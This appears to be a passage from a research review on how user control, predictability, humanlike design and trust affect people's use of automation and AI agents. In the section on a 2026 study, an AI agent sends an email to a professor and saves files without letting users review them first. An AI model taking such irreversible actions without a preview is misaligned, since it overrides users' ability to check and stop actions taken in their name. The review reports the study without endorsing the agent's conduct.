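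This result does not show that accuracy always matters more than predictability, for two reasons. The two have no common unit, so a larger increase in predictability or a smaller one in accuracy might have reversed the result. The extra toolbar also reduced the harm from unpredictability, because a user who did not find a command there could go to its usual place, whereas the accountant whose whole menu has been rearranged cannot. Maes's proposal to highlight promising films in FilmFinder without removing the others has the same advantage.

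Shneiderman's advice is therefore best supported for software that moves or removes things people already know how to find. For software that only adds a suggestion, designers may do better to improve the suggestion, which is also consistent with Horvitz's threshold for acting on a guess.

### Timing an action and its effect

People asked how much control they feel may give the answer they think the researcher wants, so psychologists have looked for an indirect measure. They most often use intentional binding. When someone presses a key and a tone follows, they tend to judge the gap between the press and the tone as shorter than it was. If something else moves their finger, the same gap seems longer. Many researchers take the shortening as a sign of agency, the sense of causing something by one's own action.

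Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, applied the measure to automated flight. Thirteen people from the French aerospace laboratory, with no particular expertise in controlling an aircraft, watched a simulated plane follow its route. Occasionally another aircraft blocked its path, and either the participant or the automation had to change the heading.

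The experiment had four levels of automation. At the lowest, the participant chose a new heading, set it with a scroll wheel and pressed a button to engage it. At the next, the system chose the heading and the participant set and engaged it. At the third, the system chose and set the heading and the participant engaged it. At the highest, the system did everything while the participant watched. A message then reported whether the planes were clear of each other, after a delay of 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds. Participants estimated the delay each time, and after each block of nine trials they rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre.

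As automation increased, participants judged the delay to be longer and rated their own part in the manoeuvre lower. At the first three levels, they pressed the same button and waited for the same message, and only the work before the button press differed. The delay estimates still rose at each step, so having chosen the heading apparently mattered as well as having pressed the button. This agrees with an experiment described in *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, in which people had the strongest sense of agency when they could choose among the most alternatives and the weakest when they had only one.

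The highest level of automation is harder to compare with the others because participants did not press anything and timed the delay from a green light and a sound instead of from their own action. This could partly explain their longer estimates. At the shortest delay, automation made no significant difference. Berberian and colleagues suggested that binding occurs within a window of time that depends on the task. This is possible, but they proposed it after seeing the result.

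They also found that, within each person, the delay estimates and the ratings moved closely together across the four levels, with an average correlation of −0.84. They took this as support for using binding to measure agency. It is weaker support than such a strong correlation would usually provide, because each person contributed only four pairs of values and raising automation changed both measures. Any two measures that automation affects steadily will correlate in this way, even if they are otherwise unrelated.

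### The dispute over binding

Critics doubt that intentional binding, the perceived shortening of time between an action and its effect, has much to do with intention. In *Understanding the Past, Predicting the Future*, Buehner (2012) found that the shortening also occurs when a machine rather than a person causes the effect. He argued that people perceive any cause and its effect as closer together in time, including when the cause is their own action. In *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action*, Suzuki, Lush and colleagues (2019) used virtual reality to match what people saw and heard, and found equally strong binding whether or not people acted intentionally.

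If the critics are right, the delay estimates in the flight experiment measure how closely participants connected the moment the command was engaged with the planes getting clear. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*, a 2019 review, interprets the result partly in this way, arguing that automation weakened both people's sense of agency and their perception of what caused what. A more ordinary explanation is that people who had just chosen and set a heading may have had less attention to spare for estimating the delay than people who had only watched.

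The dispute does not affect the direct ratings, which show that people felt they had done less when the system did more. They had in fact done less, so the experiment cannot show whether automation makes people feel less in control than they are. It also did not make the system unpredictable, since the display showed participants the heading the system had chosen. A participant could have rated her own part in causing the manoeuvre at zero and still felt relaxed.

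The ratings could still matter for safety. The introduction to *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* mentions a proposal that operators perform badly when they take over from failed automation partly because they have lost their sense of agency. Berberian and colleagues left it to later work to test whether people who feel more in control also perform better.

### Room to adjust a forecast

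A small amount of control can change whether people are willing to use a system. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) paid participants for accurate forecasts of students' percentile scores on a standardised mathematics test. Participants could rely on their own forecasts or on those of a statistical model, which they were told was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

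When people could not change the model's forecasts, only about a third chose to use it. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, about three-quarters chose to use it. In a second experiment, people were almost as willing to use the model when they could adjust its forecasts by up to 2 percentiles as when they could adjust them by up to 10. People who could make changes were also more satisfied with the process. They made better forecasts than people who had to choose between the unchanged model and their own judgement, because they stayed closer to the model.

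An adjustment of 2 percentiles can do little to reduce an average error of 17.5. People apparently wanted some influence over the result and did not much mind how small it was, much as people in the noise experiments benefited from a button they never pressed. Designers could use this to get people to accept a good forecast they would otherwise reject, but they could equally use it to make people comfortable with a bad one. A nearly useless control may provide much of the reassurance Norman requires while adding little of the safety he also requires.

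These experiments are more relevant to reliance and satisfaction than to anxiety. The model also took no action by itself, since it only produced a number when asked and the participant submitted it.

### An agent that asks only about secrets

Agents built on language models act by themselves, and researchers can vary how often the agents ask permission. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*, gave 450 people in the United States an agent that spoke for them in a group chat. The chat was either a weekly work meeting with two colleagues or a discussion of a family trip with two relatives, and software played the colleagues and relatives. Beforehand, participants had listed true things they would not want these colleagues or relatives to know. The instructions gave examples such as a therapist's appointment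 or credit card debt.

The agent wrote five messages for each participant. A third of the participants had to approve or edit every message before the agent sent it. Another third could only watch. For the rest, the agent sent messages by itself but waited for the participant's approval when a second model flagged something sensitive, an approach Zhang and colleagues call risk-contingent autonomy. They also varied whether the agent could read everything the participant had supplied, only the harmless items, or nothing.

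When the agent could read everything, people whose agent asked only about sensitive messages felt more in control than people who approved every message, by an estimated 0.48 points on a five-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.84). This is surprising because the people who approved every message could have stopped any of them.

The advantage depended on the agent having access to secrets. When it had only harmless information or none, the people who approved every message were the most likely of all to feel in control, at 86%. People who could only watch an agent with access to everything were the least likely, at 42%. The questions were specifically about control over personal information, so they would not measure whether people felt unable to stop the agent in other ways.

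Zhang and colleagues suggest that constant requests for approval tire people and shift responsibility onto them. That may happen over a working day, but these participants approved only five messages. The warnings can't explain the difference either, because the agent used the same ones at every level of autonomy. Perhaps people who expected the agent to carry on by itself were reassured when it stopped on reaching a secret, while people who were already approving everything saw just another message to check.

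The records of what people did give a different picture from what they felt. There were 50 people in each group, and among those whose agent could read everything, every person's agent wrote at least one message that revealed a secret. The figures for the two groups that could intervene were:

| | Approved every message | Approved only flagged messages |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed that the agent's messages contained something sensitive | 31 | 34 |
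| Noticed, and removed at least one sensitive item | 30 | 28 |
| Had at least one secret that the detector missed | 15 | 21 |

Zhang and colleagues emphasise the first row, in which people with the more selective agent did slightly better, but a difference of three people is weak evidence, and the order is reversed in the second row. The third row is more relevant to actual control. People who approved every message could still catch a secret that the detector had missed. The selective agent sent such messages without asking, so 21 of its 50 users had no chance to stop at least one secret from being sent. As a group, the selective agent's users felt more in control although they had less control.

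The closest the study came to measuring anxiety was a single question, on a seven-point scale, about how concerned people were for their privacy. In the condition with full access to the secrets, concern was about 0.8 points lower for the selective agent than for the one that always asked. Concern about privacy in a simulated chat is a kind of worry, but it is not the same as feeling anxious at the time.

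### An email sent without a preview

In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) studied OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer and can search files, run commands and send messages. Twenty computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech used it for five tasks in a session of about 45 minutes, with invented documents and a test email account. After each task, they rated from 1 to 5 how well the agent had done, how much they trusted it and how much they wanted it to ask before acting. The table gives the average ratings.

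| Task | Success | Trust | Wish to be asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Find the right version of an assignment to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students said in their written comments that the agent had sent the email without asking, although the task had told them to have the agent draft and send it. One student acknowledged having asked for the email to be sent but still thought the agent should have let a person review it first. Eight students were also surprised that the agent had saved a file while planning the schedule.

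Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret", meaning that people regret an action they did not authorise even though the agent carried it out well. The ratings only partly support this. Students wanted to be asked about the email far more than about anything else, but they also rated it the least successful of the five tasks, so some of the lost trust may have come from a mediocre email.

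They also argue that people withdraw trust when an action is irreversible and visible to others, not just when the stakes are high. Students trusted the agent with the submission task about as much as with the easy tasks, even though the stakes were higher. But in that task the agent only identified a file, which the student could check before doing anything. The comparison shows that high stakes alone don't make people withdraw trust, but it can't show whether they object to the irreversibility, the visibility or the lack of a preview, because the email task combined all three.

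The study did not include an agent that showed the email before sending it, so it is unknown how much a preview would have raised trust or the feeling of control. It also had no anxiety scale, but one student wrote that it was "scary" to see the agent send emails and change files without permission. That comment is about the closest this group of studies comes to the reaction Shneiderman described.

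The students' answers are fairly consistent with the finding that people did not feel most in control when they had to approve every message about their secrets. The students were content to let the agent search and compare, but wanted it to ask them about the email. A program that asks at the right moments might satisfy both groups. It would still leave people exposed whenever it failed to recognise such a moment, as happened with the secrets the detector missed.

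### When people delegate and when they do it themselves

People's stated preferences may differ from what they do when they can either do a task themselves or delegate it. In *Delegating or Doing?* (Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues, 2026), 73 undergraduates completed 16 tasks, such as writing a post or deleting an account, in a program for managing a website's posts and users. One group used only the ordinary screens. A second group could also ask an assistant in a chat window to do the task. A third had the same options but was told to rely on the assistant as much as possible.

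The third group clicked least, about 6 times per task, compared with 8 in the group that had a free choice and 10 in the group without an assistant. The average task took 47, 52 and 48 seconds respectively, but these differences were not significant. Asking the assistant for something, waiting for it and checking the result evidently took about as long as doing it by hand.

Participants used the assistant as much for deleting things as for looking things up, sending it an average of 0.39 messages per task in both cases. They used it least for editing existing items, at 0.25 messages per task, but the differences between types of task were not significant. These results don't support the idea that people protect themselves by keeping risky actions in their own hands, which would have meant less use of the assistant for deleting.

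This finding is in tension with the students' wish to approve an email before it was sent, but the two may be compatible because the deleted posts were part of an experiment and nobody outside it would see that they were gone. The program also moved automatically to the relevant page after the assistant acted, so people could see at once what had changed. Dizon and colleagues point out that counting messages is a crude measure, since someone may delegate a deletion as readily as a search but word the request more carefully.

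Use of the assistant depended much more on the person than on the type of task. Differences between individuals accounted for about half the variation in use, and the instruction to rely on the assistant raised average use only modestly. Some people given that instruction used it on many tasks and others hardly at all. Dizon and colleagues suspect that a general tendency to trust machines explains these differences, but they did not ask participants about trust, felt control or anxiety. Someone who avoided the assistant may have been uneasy about it, or may just have found it quicker to click.

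## Experiments on lifelike faces, characters and behaviour

Researchers studied predictability using menus, toolbars and forecasting models that had no face or personality. Shneiderman's sentence was about software that its designers believe is lifelike, and he later claimed that humanlike design itself makes people more anxious. To test that claim, researchers have to vary how human a system seems while keeping what it does the same.

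A system can seem human in at least three ways. It can look human, with a face or body on the screen. It can converse like a person, with sympathy, jokes or small talk. It can also appear to have a mind of its own, for example by starting things nobody asked for. Designers often combine these, but any of them can occur alone. In *Designing Agents as if People Mattered*, Thomas Erickson recalls a Saturday evening in an Apple building when an energy management system turned off the lights because it was outside working hours. A six-year-old girl asked, "Who turned out the lights?", and her father replied that the computer had. The system had no face and did not speak, but the father still described it as something that acts.

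### What the failed products can show

Shneiderman listed bank terminals, Microsoft's BOB, talking cars, teaching programs and postal service machines as humanlike designs that had failed. In the debates he named one of the postal machines, the Postal Buddy, and concluded that the social interface "is not to be the future of computing" (Shneiderman and Maes). A year later he told *Forbes* that a chatty bank machine may seem cute on the first encounter but is "just an annoying distraction" on the second (Shook, 1998, *Banks that chat and other irrelevancies*). If he was right about the second encounter, a single-session experiment could make a character look better than it is.

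No one can tell from the failures alone which feature caused them. A talking bank machine also takes longer to use, because listening is slower than reading, and Shneiderman complained in the interview that speech was much too slow. Customers might have avoided the machine for that reason even if they liked its humanlike manner. Testing whether that manner was at fault would require comparing the machine with an equally slow one that was not humanlike.

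Users can also respond very differently to similar products. *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020) gives the example of two chatbots built with the same techniques. Xiaoice attracted millions of monthly users, while Tay drew antisocial exchanges with trolls and its makers withdrew it.

Shneiderman's forecast has not held up in the market. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of people using conversational systems such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude at more than a billion. If the failures of the 1990s counted against humanlike design, this success should count in its favour, although people may use these chatbots because they are useful, and tolerate their humanlike manner or not notice it. In 1998 Shneiderman also offered to bet 1% of his net worth against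 1% of Bill Gates's on the future of speech interaction, but the popularity of typed conversation doesn't settle that bet.

### The Office Assistant's looks and its interruptions

The best-known failure is the Office Assistant, an animated paper clip usually called Clippy, which *Intelligent Failures* (Baym, Shifman and colleagues, 2019) dates to between 1996 and 2006. Users disliked it so much that in 1998 Microsoft asked Clifford Nass, a Stanford professor, for evidence that it could be improved at all. Nass wrote in *How I Made Clippy Lovable* that the mere mention of its name produced a hatred people usually reserve for "jilted lovers and mortal enemies".

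Clippy had a cartoon body, spoke to users in everyday language and offered help they had not requested, so it was lifelike in appearance, speech and behaviour. Baym and colleagues also describe it as falling critically short in its ability to assist, and that failure would have annoyed people whatever it looked like.

In his 2003 Stanford undergraduate thesis, *Why People Hate the Paperclip*, Swartz tried to separate some of these causes by interviewing Word users and running an experiment with different assistants. He asked whether the idea of such an assistant was bad or Microsoft had merely carried it out badly, and concluded that both were true, according to The Harvard Crimson's *What Not to Do With a Paper Clip*. He thought the main fault was that the program offered, unasked, to help people write letters. He also found that some users considered Clippy helpful and even entertaining.

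Horvitz's rule for acting on a guess explains why Clippy's offer to help with a letter was so irritating. Someone writing a letter doesn't necessarily want help, even if Clippy has guessed the task correctly. One Harvard student told the *Crimson* that he had learned to write letters in grade two. A correct guess had almost no benefit for him, so the threshold for interrupting him should have been close to certainty. The same offer would have been wrong just as often in a plain box without the character.

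Swartz found that people's reactions to an assistant could also depend on whether it appeared as a character, whether it was polite or told jokes, and its label (what the user or the program called it). The label was especially influential when combined with the other two. Perhaps people expect something called an "assistant" to take account of what they can already do, and forgive a "tip" that doesn't.

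Allen Cypher's EAGER, which Shneiderman had described, makes it harder to blame Clippy's problems on the cartoon alone. The program monitored people's work in HyperCard, and when it detected two similar sequences of actions, a small smiling cat appeared and offered to carry out the rest. Cypher tested it with seven people, and Shneiderman called its success on two specific tasks encouraging. Like Clippy, the cat was a cartoon that appeared uninvited, but it offered to take over a chore the user had just done twice, so the user was much more likely to want the help.

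Nass thought people judged Clippy as they would judge a person. He called it "utterly clueless" about how to treat people, in a remark quoted in BBC Science Focus' *We all hated Clippy the Microsoft Office assistant*. His view is consistent with users' anger at Clippy, since few people hate a badly designed dialogue box. It also suggests that users react worse to a mistake when a character makes it, because they see bad manners as well as a bad guess.

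None of this is evidence of anxiety. Annoyance at an interruption is a different feeling, and people who disliked Clippy could turn it off. The Harvard Crimson reported that Swartz kept his turned off.

### Adding a face

Walker, Sproull and Subramani (1994), in *Using a Human Face in an Interface*, had people answer a questionnaire on a computer. Some read the questions as text, while others heard a synthesised face speak them. Those who had the face spent longer, made fewer mistakes and wrote more comments than those who read the text. A stern face strengthened all three effects compared with a neutral one, but people liked the stern face and the experience less.

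People apparently made more effort when a humanlike face asked the questions. That is useful in a questionnaire, but the results for the stern face show that people can try harder without feeling more comfortable. The experiment added a voice along with the face, so either could explain the difference between the text and the talking face. The comparison between the two faces is easier to interpret because both spoke.

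The effect of a face is usually small. *A meta-analysis of the impact of the inclusion and realism* (Yee, Bailenson and Rickertsen, 2007) reviewed 46 studies that compared interfaces with and without a humanlike figure, and combined 25 of them statistically. Adding a face explained about 2.5% of the variation in the results. Roughly, if we picked one user of each version at random, the user of the version that did better on average would score higher about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if the face made no difference.

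The effects were larger on people's answers in questionnaires and interviews than on their performance or memory. Adding a figure had more effect than animating it more realistically. However, strong opposite effects can cancel out in such averages, and a face that reassures one user may unsettle another.

Improving a figure's face without improving its behaviour may also make the figure less convincing. Bailenson, Swinth and colleagues varied the appearance and behaviour of figures in virtual reality separately, and measured how strongly people felt they were with another person. This feeling was weakest when appearance and behaviour were badly mismatched, for instance when a figure looked human but did not behave like a person.

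Characters can help people learn. *Multimedia Learning with Animated Pedagogical Agents* (Wang, Li and Zhao, 2021) combined studies of on-screen teaching characters, which direct a learner's attention to the right part of a lesson. Learners with a character scored 0.45 standard deviations higher on applying the material to new problems and 0.23 higher on remembering it. Shneiderman had counted humanlike teaching programs among the failures, so this is some evidence that such designs can work.

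### A character that watches

The most direct test of anxiety is *The Effects of Animated Characters on Anxiety, Task Performance, and Evaluations* (Rickenberg and Reeves, 2000). In the experiment, 84 Stanford students did difficult tasks, such as comparing mutual funds or choosing computer parts, on copies of two commercial websites. Some students saw no character. Others saw a cartoon man, about an inch and a half tall, who read a book at the bottom of the screen and occasionally stretched or scratched his head. For a third group, the same man appeared to look at the student and the page, photographed the page, and made notes when the student entered answers.

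Afterwards the students filled in a modified version of a standard questionnaire on state anxiety. Those with the watching character were clearly the most anxious, and they completed fewer tasks correctly than either of the other groups. Students with the idle character were only slightly more anxious than those with no character, and the difference was not significant at the usual level, even on a lenient one-tailed test (p = 0.08). Both characters looked the same, so the extra anxiety must have come from the watching character's behaviour.

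Rickenberg and Reeves report the same test statistic, t = 4.6, for the watching character against the idle one and against no character. One of these figures is probably wrong, since both can hardly be correct if the idle character raised anxiety slightly. If the groups were of equal size, the overall test implies a t of about 3.1 for the comparison with the idle character. That is still a clear difference, so the main result still holds.

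This is good evidence that a lifelike character can make people anxious, but it supports a narrower claim than Shneiderman's. The character seemed to be judging the student's work, but it did not change the website, take over a task or do anything the student might need to undo. Rickenberg and Reeves point out that human observers and faceless electronic monitoring make people anxious in the same way. They also cite workplace research in which monitoring did less harm when people believed they could prevent or delay it, even if they never did. Similarly, people in the noise experiments benefited from a button they did not press. A visible way to dismiss the character might have had a similar effect, but the experiment did not include one.

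Rickenberg and Reeves also compared students by whether they thought their successes depended on themselves or on other people and chance. They had given 159 people a questionnaire on this and chosen the 42 at each extreme. When the character watched, students who credited other people and chance were more anxious than those who credited themselves. But Rickenberg and Reeves advised designers to avoid characters for self-reliant users and suggested that characters might help people who feel they lack control. Their anxiety results are a reason not to give such people a character that watches.

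### Machines that seem to have minds

In *Venturing into the Uncanny Valley of Mind*, Stein and Ohler (2017) showed 92 people the same recorded virtual reality scene, in which two characters had an emotional, sympathetic conversation. They varied only what participants believed about the characters. Some participants believed that humans controlled the characters, and others that a computer did. Within each group, some believed that the characters were following a script, and others that they were acting for themselves.

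People found the scene eeriest when they believed the characters were artificial intelligences acting on their own. Ratings of how human and attractive the characters looked did not differ significantly between the groups. The unease therefore came from the idea of a machine that understood feelings, and a less realistic face might not have removed it.

The participants were watching a conversation and had not delegated anything to the characters, so the eeriness they felt is quite different from the anxiety of a user whose agent has just sent an email. The experiment does show that people can find a system more disturbing because they believe it decides for itself, even when its behaviour is the same.

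*Can We Control It?* (Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck, 2017) examined control more directly. The study presented people with robots that either could or could not disregard human commands. People saw the robots that could disregard commands as a greater threat to jobs, safety and resources, and to human distinctiveness. These robots also made people more negative about robots in general and more opposed to robotics research.

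This supports the idea that a loss of control worries people more than a humanlike appearance does. It is also the least surprising result of the group, because the description of the robots included the loss of control. Software companies do not usually advertise that a product may ignore its instructions, so users are more likely to find out when it does something they did not want. Their general attitude to robots is a poor guide to how frightened they will be at that moment.

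### Humanlike chatbots in ten countries

At the 1997 debate, an audience member predicted that once a computer talks, nobody can stop people from treating it as human. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues tested a similar idea with typed conversation. In their first study, 1,100 people in ten countries chatted in their own languages with GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, for about four minutes. They knew it was a chatbot, and it was instructed not to pretend to be human.

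Almost 68% of participants still rated the chatbot as somewhat or completely humanlike. On similar scales, 90% rated it as intelligent, 78% as empathetic and 75% as conscious. But when Schimmelpfennig and colleagues asked people to describe why it seemed human or not, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. They mentioned how well the conversation flowed (32%), whether the chatbot understood their point of view (24%) and how fast it answered (23%). The high score for consciousness may therefore be partly due to the question, since people asked to rate a chatbot on a scale have to choose a rating.

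Average ratings were higher in Brazil, Egypt, India, Indonesia, Mexico and Nigeria than in Germany, Japan, South Korea and the United States. Japan's lower ratings fit poorly with a common theory, which Schimmelpfennig and colleagues mention, that Japanese religious traditions make people more inclined to see human qualities in machines.

The second study was an experiment with 2,400 people, 400 from each of six countries. It varied two sets of features:

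- **Design.** The more human version had a name such as Alex, a human emoji as its picture, an informal style and answers of varying speed and length. The other had a robot emoji and gave steady, neutral answers.
- **Sociability.** The more human version was warm and sympathetic, asked social questions and adapted to the user's style. The other kept to facts and the task.

Humanlike design alone raised ratings of how human the chatbot seemed by 0.20 points on a five-point scale, and sociability alone raised them by 0.18. The two together raised ratings by 0.39, almost exactly the sum, so a friendly manner apparently worked about as well with a robot emoji as with a human one. But the humanlike design combined conversational features with a name and picture, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the name and picture.

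Schimmelpfennig and colleagues studied how making a chatbot more humanlike affected trust. They measured trust with survey questions and a trust game played for real incentives, in which a player hands something over and hopes for a fair return. Humanlike features that raised trust or engagement in some countries could reduce it in others. These results count against any general rule that humanlike design either wins trust or puts people off.

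The differences between countries are less certain than the overall result, because only about 100 people in each country used each of the four versions of the chatbot. The most humanlike version seemed significantly more human in Brazil, Germany and the United States, but not in Egypt, India or Japan. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues describe these comparisons as exploratory. Because the study concerned engagement and trust in a conversation about harmless subjects, it does not show whether a humanlike manner makes people more or less anxious when an assistant can spend their money or delete their files.

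### When people like the system too much

Lifelike systems can also attract more trust than they deserve, whereas Shneiderman mainly feared that they would repel people. In the website experiment, students with the watching character trusted the site most, even though its content was the same for everyone and they got more of their own answers wrong. The evidence for this finding is weaker than for the one on anxiety. The overall test was significant, but the statistic printed for the direct comparison between the watching character and no character, t = 1.2, is too small to be significant.

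Liking an assistant can be a danger if it leads people to check its work less. In an imaginary example, a warm assistant and a curt one each prepare 100 expense claims and make 20 mistakes. An employee who checks a random half of the curt assistant's claims will find about 10 of its mistakes and miss about 10. If she likes the warm one and checks only a random quarter of its claims, she will find about 5 and miss about 15, though she may feel more at ease and more in control.

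Whether a warm manner has this effect depends partly on whether people mistake warmth for ability. In the experiment by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, participants did not rate the more humanlike chatbots as significantly more intelligent or competent than the plain ones. That is mildly reassuring, but 90% of people in the first study had already called the chatbot intelligent, which left little room for the rating to rise.

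A friendly manner can also make people trust a system less once they recognise it as false. *Computers as Bad Social Actors* (2023) lists behaviour that people found inappropriate in software, including embarrassing them in public, treating them in a way that did not suit the system's role and expressing obviously false personal care. The last resembles Shneiderman's 1979 complaint that customers come to see a bank terminal's greeting as a deception. Misplaced trust does harm when users don't notice it, so a study that only asks people how much they like an assistant would miss it. Researchers could detect it by having a warm assistant and a plain one make the same mistakes and counting how many the users of each catch.

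## Experiments on when operators trust and use automation

An employee who checks too few of a likeable assistant's expense claims relies on it more than its error rate justifies. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley called this misuse, and warned that it can lead people to miss failures or make biased decisions. Disuse is the opposite mistake, rejecting automation that would have helped. Shneiderman's anxious user, who avoids an agent because she can't tell what it will do, may be an example. Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues noted in *A Framework of Automation Use* (2001) that people often make both mistakes.

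Both terms describe what people do, not how they feel. Someone may calmly reject a good machine because she thinks she can do better, or anxiously rely on a bad one because she has no time to do the work herself.

### The cost of misplaced trust

Suppose an inspector sorts machine parts by eye and is right 80% of the time. An automatic aid is right 90% of the time, but she thinks it is right only 70% of the time. So she sorts the parts herself and makes 20 errors in every 100, ten more than the aid would have made. If the aid were right only 60% of the time but she thought it was right 90% of the time, she would let it do the sorting, and it would make 40 errors in every 100 instead of her 20.

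Her choice makes sense in both cases, given what she believes. In the first, engineers could improve the aid to 99% and she would still make 20 errors, because she still would not use it. A friendlier design that raised her trust would help in the first case but do harm in the second. This is why *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, advised engineers to "design for appropriate trust not greater trust".

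Trust can be inappropriate even when it is about right on average. Lee and See use the term "resolution" for how closely a person's trust follows differences in what a machine can do. An inspector has poor resolution if she trusts every aid as if it were right 75% of the time, whether it is actually right 50% or 99% of the time. Lee and See use "specificity" for how far trust distinguishes between a machine's parts, or between one moment and another. An inspector whose trust has high specificity might trust the aid to check steel but not brass, or trust it less after its camera gets dirty.

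### What trust rests on

According to Lee and See, people base their trust in a machine on information about its performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the machine does and how well it has done it, process is how it works, and purpose is why its designers built it. For example, a clerk may trust a payments program because it has paid the right amount every month, because she knows it compares each invoice with an order, or because its designers built it for the kind of supplier she deals with.

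Each kind of information helps the clerk in a different situation. The program's record is of little use when an invoice first arrives in a foreign currency, but if she knows how the program reads amounts, she may guess that it will make a mistake. Lee and See argue that trust based on only one kind of information can be volatile. If the clerk knows only the program's record, she cannot tell whether one wrong payment is a rare error or a sign of many more.

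Muir and Moray, who studied operators of a simulated plant, reported that trust was based first on faith in the machine, then on its dependability, and finally on its predictability. Trust between people usually develops in the reverse order, with faith last. Lee and See point out that the operators had read what the automation was for before they saw it work, so they had little else to go on at first. Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021) replicated the study with undergraduates in *Revisiting human-machine trust* and found that faith was not the best predictor of overall trust. The two results are compatible if, as Lee and See think, trust depends on the information people have at the time rather than developing in fixed stages.

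### The pasteurisation plant

Muir and Moray used a simulated milk pasteurisation plant, and Lee and Moray also simulated a pasteurisation plant. This kind of simulation is called a microworld. It keeps the essentials of a real system but is simple enough for a controlled experiment. In the experiment that Lee and Moray published in 1992, participants controlled two pumps and a heater, and could run each by hand or switch it to automatic. On trials 26 and 40, a pump did not respond accurately. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) describes a sharp fall in trust after these failures.

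Trust recovered gradually after a brief fault. When a fault continued, trust kept falling until the operators understood the problem and learned to work around it. Lee and Moray described these changes with an equation, whose main part *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (2024) gives as

Trust(*t*) = φ₁ × Trust(*t* − 1) + A₁ × Performance(*t*) + A₁ × φ₂ × Performance(*t* − 1)

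Here *t* is the trial number. The first term carries over some of the trust from the previous trial, and φ₁ determines how much. The second adds the effect of the plant's current performance, and the third adds the effect of its performance on the previous trial. The full model also included whether a pump fault had occurred.

The carry-over explains why a fault still affects trust after an engineer has repaired it. Suppose, for illustration, that φ₁ is 0.6 and a fault lowers an operator's trust by 3 points on a ten-point scale. If nothing else goes wrong, her trust will be 1.8 points below normal on the next trial, 1.1 on the one after, and 0.2 after five trials. With φ₁ at 0.9, it would still be 1.8 points below normal after five trials. A designer who measures trust just after a failure will therefore find a larger drop than one who waits.

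The equation does not explain all of the results. Lee and See report that trust did not fully recover when the automation became more reliable again, and suggest that operators who had switched to manual control could no longer see how well the automatic pump worked. Failures also tend to lower trust more than successes raise it, but the equation's performance terms give equal weight to improvements and declines of the same size. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) addresses this by switching between several linear equations, so that trust can respond differently to good and bad performance.

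The operators' distrust was fairly specific, in that a fault in one automatic controller did not reduce their trust in similar controllers that worked independently of it. This is sensible in a plant, where the operator can see which pump has failed. Users may find it harder to limit their distrust in this way with a software assistant that is presented as one helper for everything. If it books the wrong flight, a user has no obvious way to tell whether the same fault could affect how it handles her bank account.

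A fault's predictability mattered as much as its size. Lee and See cite experiments, including Muir and Moray's, in which a small fault with unpredictable effects damaged trust more than a large but constant error. An operator whose pump always delivers 10% less than she asks for can compensate by asking for about 11% more, but she can't compensate this way if the pump is sometimes 3% high and sometimes 3% low.

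This is some of the best support for Shneiderman's view that people need to be able to predict a machine to trust it. An operator with an erratic pump has to keep correcting it or take over, whereas users of the adaptive toolbar could fall back on the ordinary menu.

### Trust compared with self-confidence

Whether operators use automation depends on both their trust in it and their confidence in doing the job by hand. In his doctoral thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, Lee (1992) asked operators of the simulated plant to rate both. They tended to use the automatic controllers when their trust was higher than their self-confidence, and to work by hand when it was lower. A model that combined trust, self-confidence and each operator's individual bias accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in the use of the three controllers.

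Those are high figures for a model of human behaviour, but we can't tell from them how much trust contributed. Some operators leaned towards manual or automatic control throughout, so some of the model's accuracy comes from including each person's bias. The biases are more than a statistical adjustment, though, because Lee found in his third experiment that they corresponded to the operators' general attitudes towards automation.

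Comparing operators' trust in automation with their self-confidence helps explain why the same fault can affect people differently. In one study that Lee and See describe, errors by a car's navigation aid reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city, who could manage without it, than among drivers in an unfamiliar one.

Self-confidence can also be wrong. In another experiment, people had more confidence in themselves than in an automatic system, even though the system was based on their own behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did. Preventing disuse may therefore require showing people their own error rate as well as the machine's. The inspector who thinks a 90%-reliable aid is right only 70% of the time would start using it if she learned that it was better than she thought. She would also start using it if she came to believe that she herself was right only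 65% of the time, but that belief would be false and would lead her to accept a bad aid later.

Small differences in initial trust may grow. Suppose two operators each have a self-confidence of 80, but one's trust in the pump's automatic controller is 81 and the other's is 79. The first switches it on, sees it work, and trusts it more. The second runs the pump by hand and learns nothing about the controller, so her trust doesn't change. Lee and See suggest that this feedback may explain some of the large differences between people, and why some operators settle into fully manual or fully automatic control. An anxious user who never tries an agent may also remain wary of it, however good it becomes.

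### Reliable machines and missed failures

Trust can also reinforce itself and lead to complacency, in which people stop checking a machine because they assume it is working. Lee found in his fourth experiment that operators looked more often at automation they did not trust. Operators who trust a machine may therefore miss its occasional faults, which lets their trust keep growing.

Lee and See summarise a 1993 study by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh as showing that people can trust highly reliable automation too much and miss its failures when they have several other tasks besides monitoring it. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, people whose only task was monitoring caught almost every failure. This suggests that people miss failures at least partly because of how they divide their attention, although they may also lose awareness of what is happening when they only watch.

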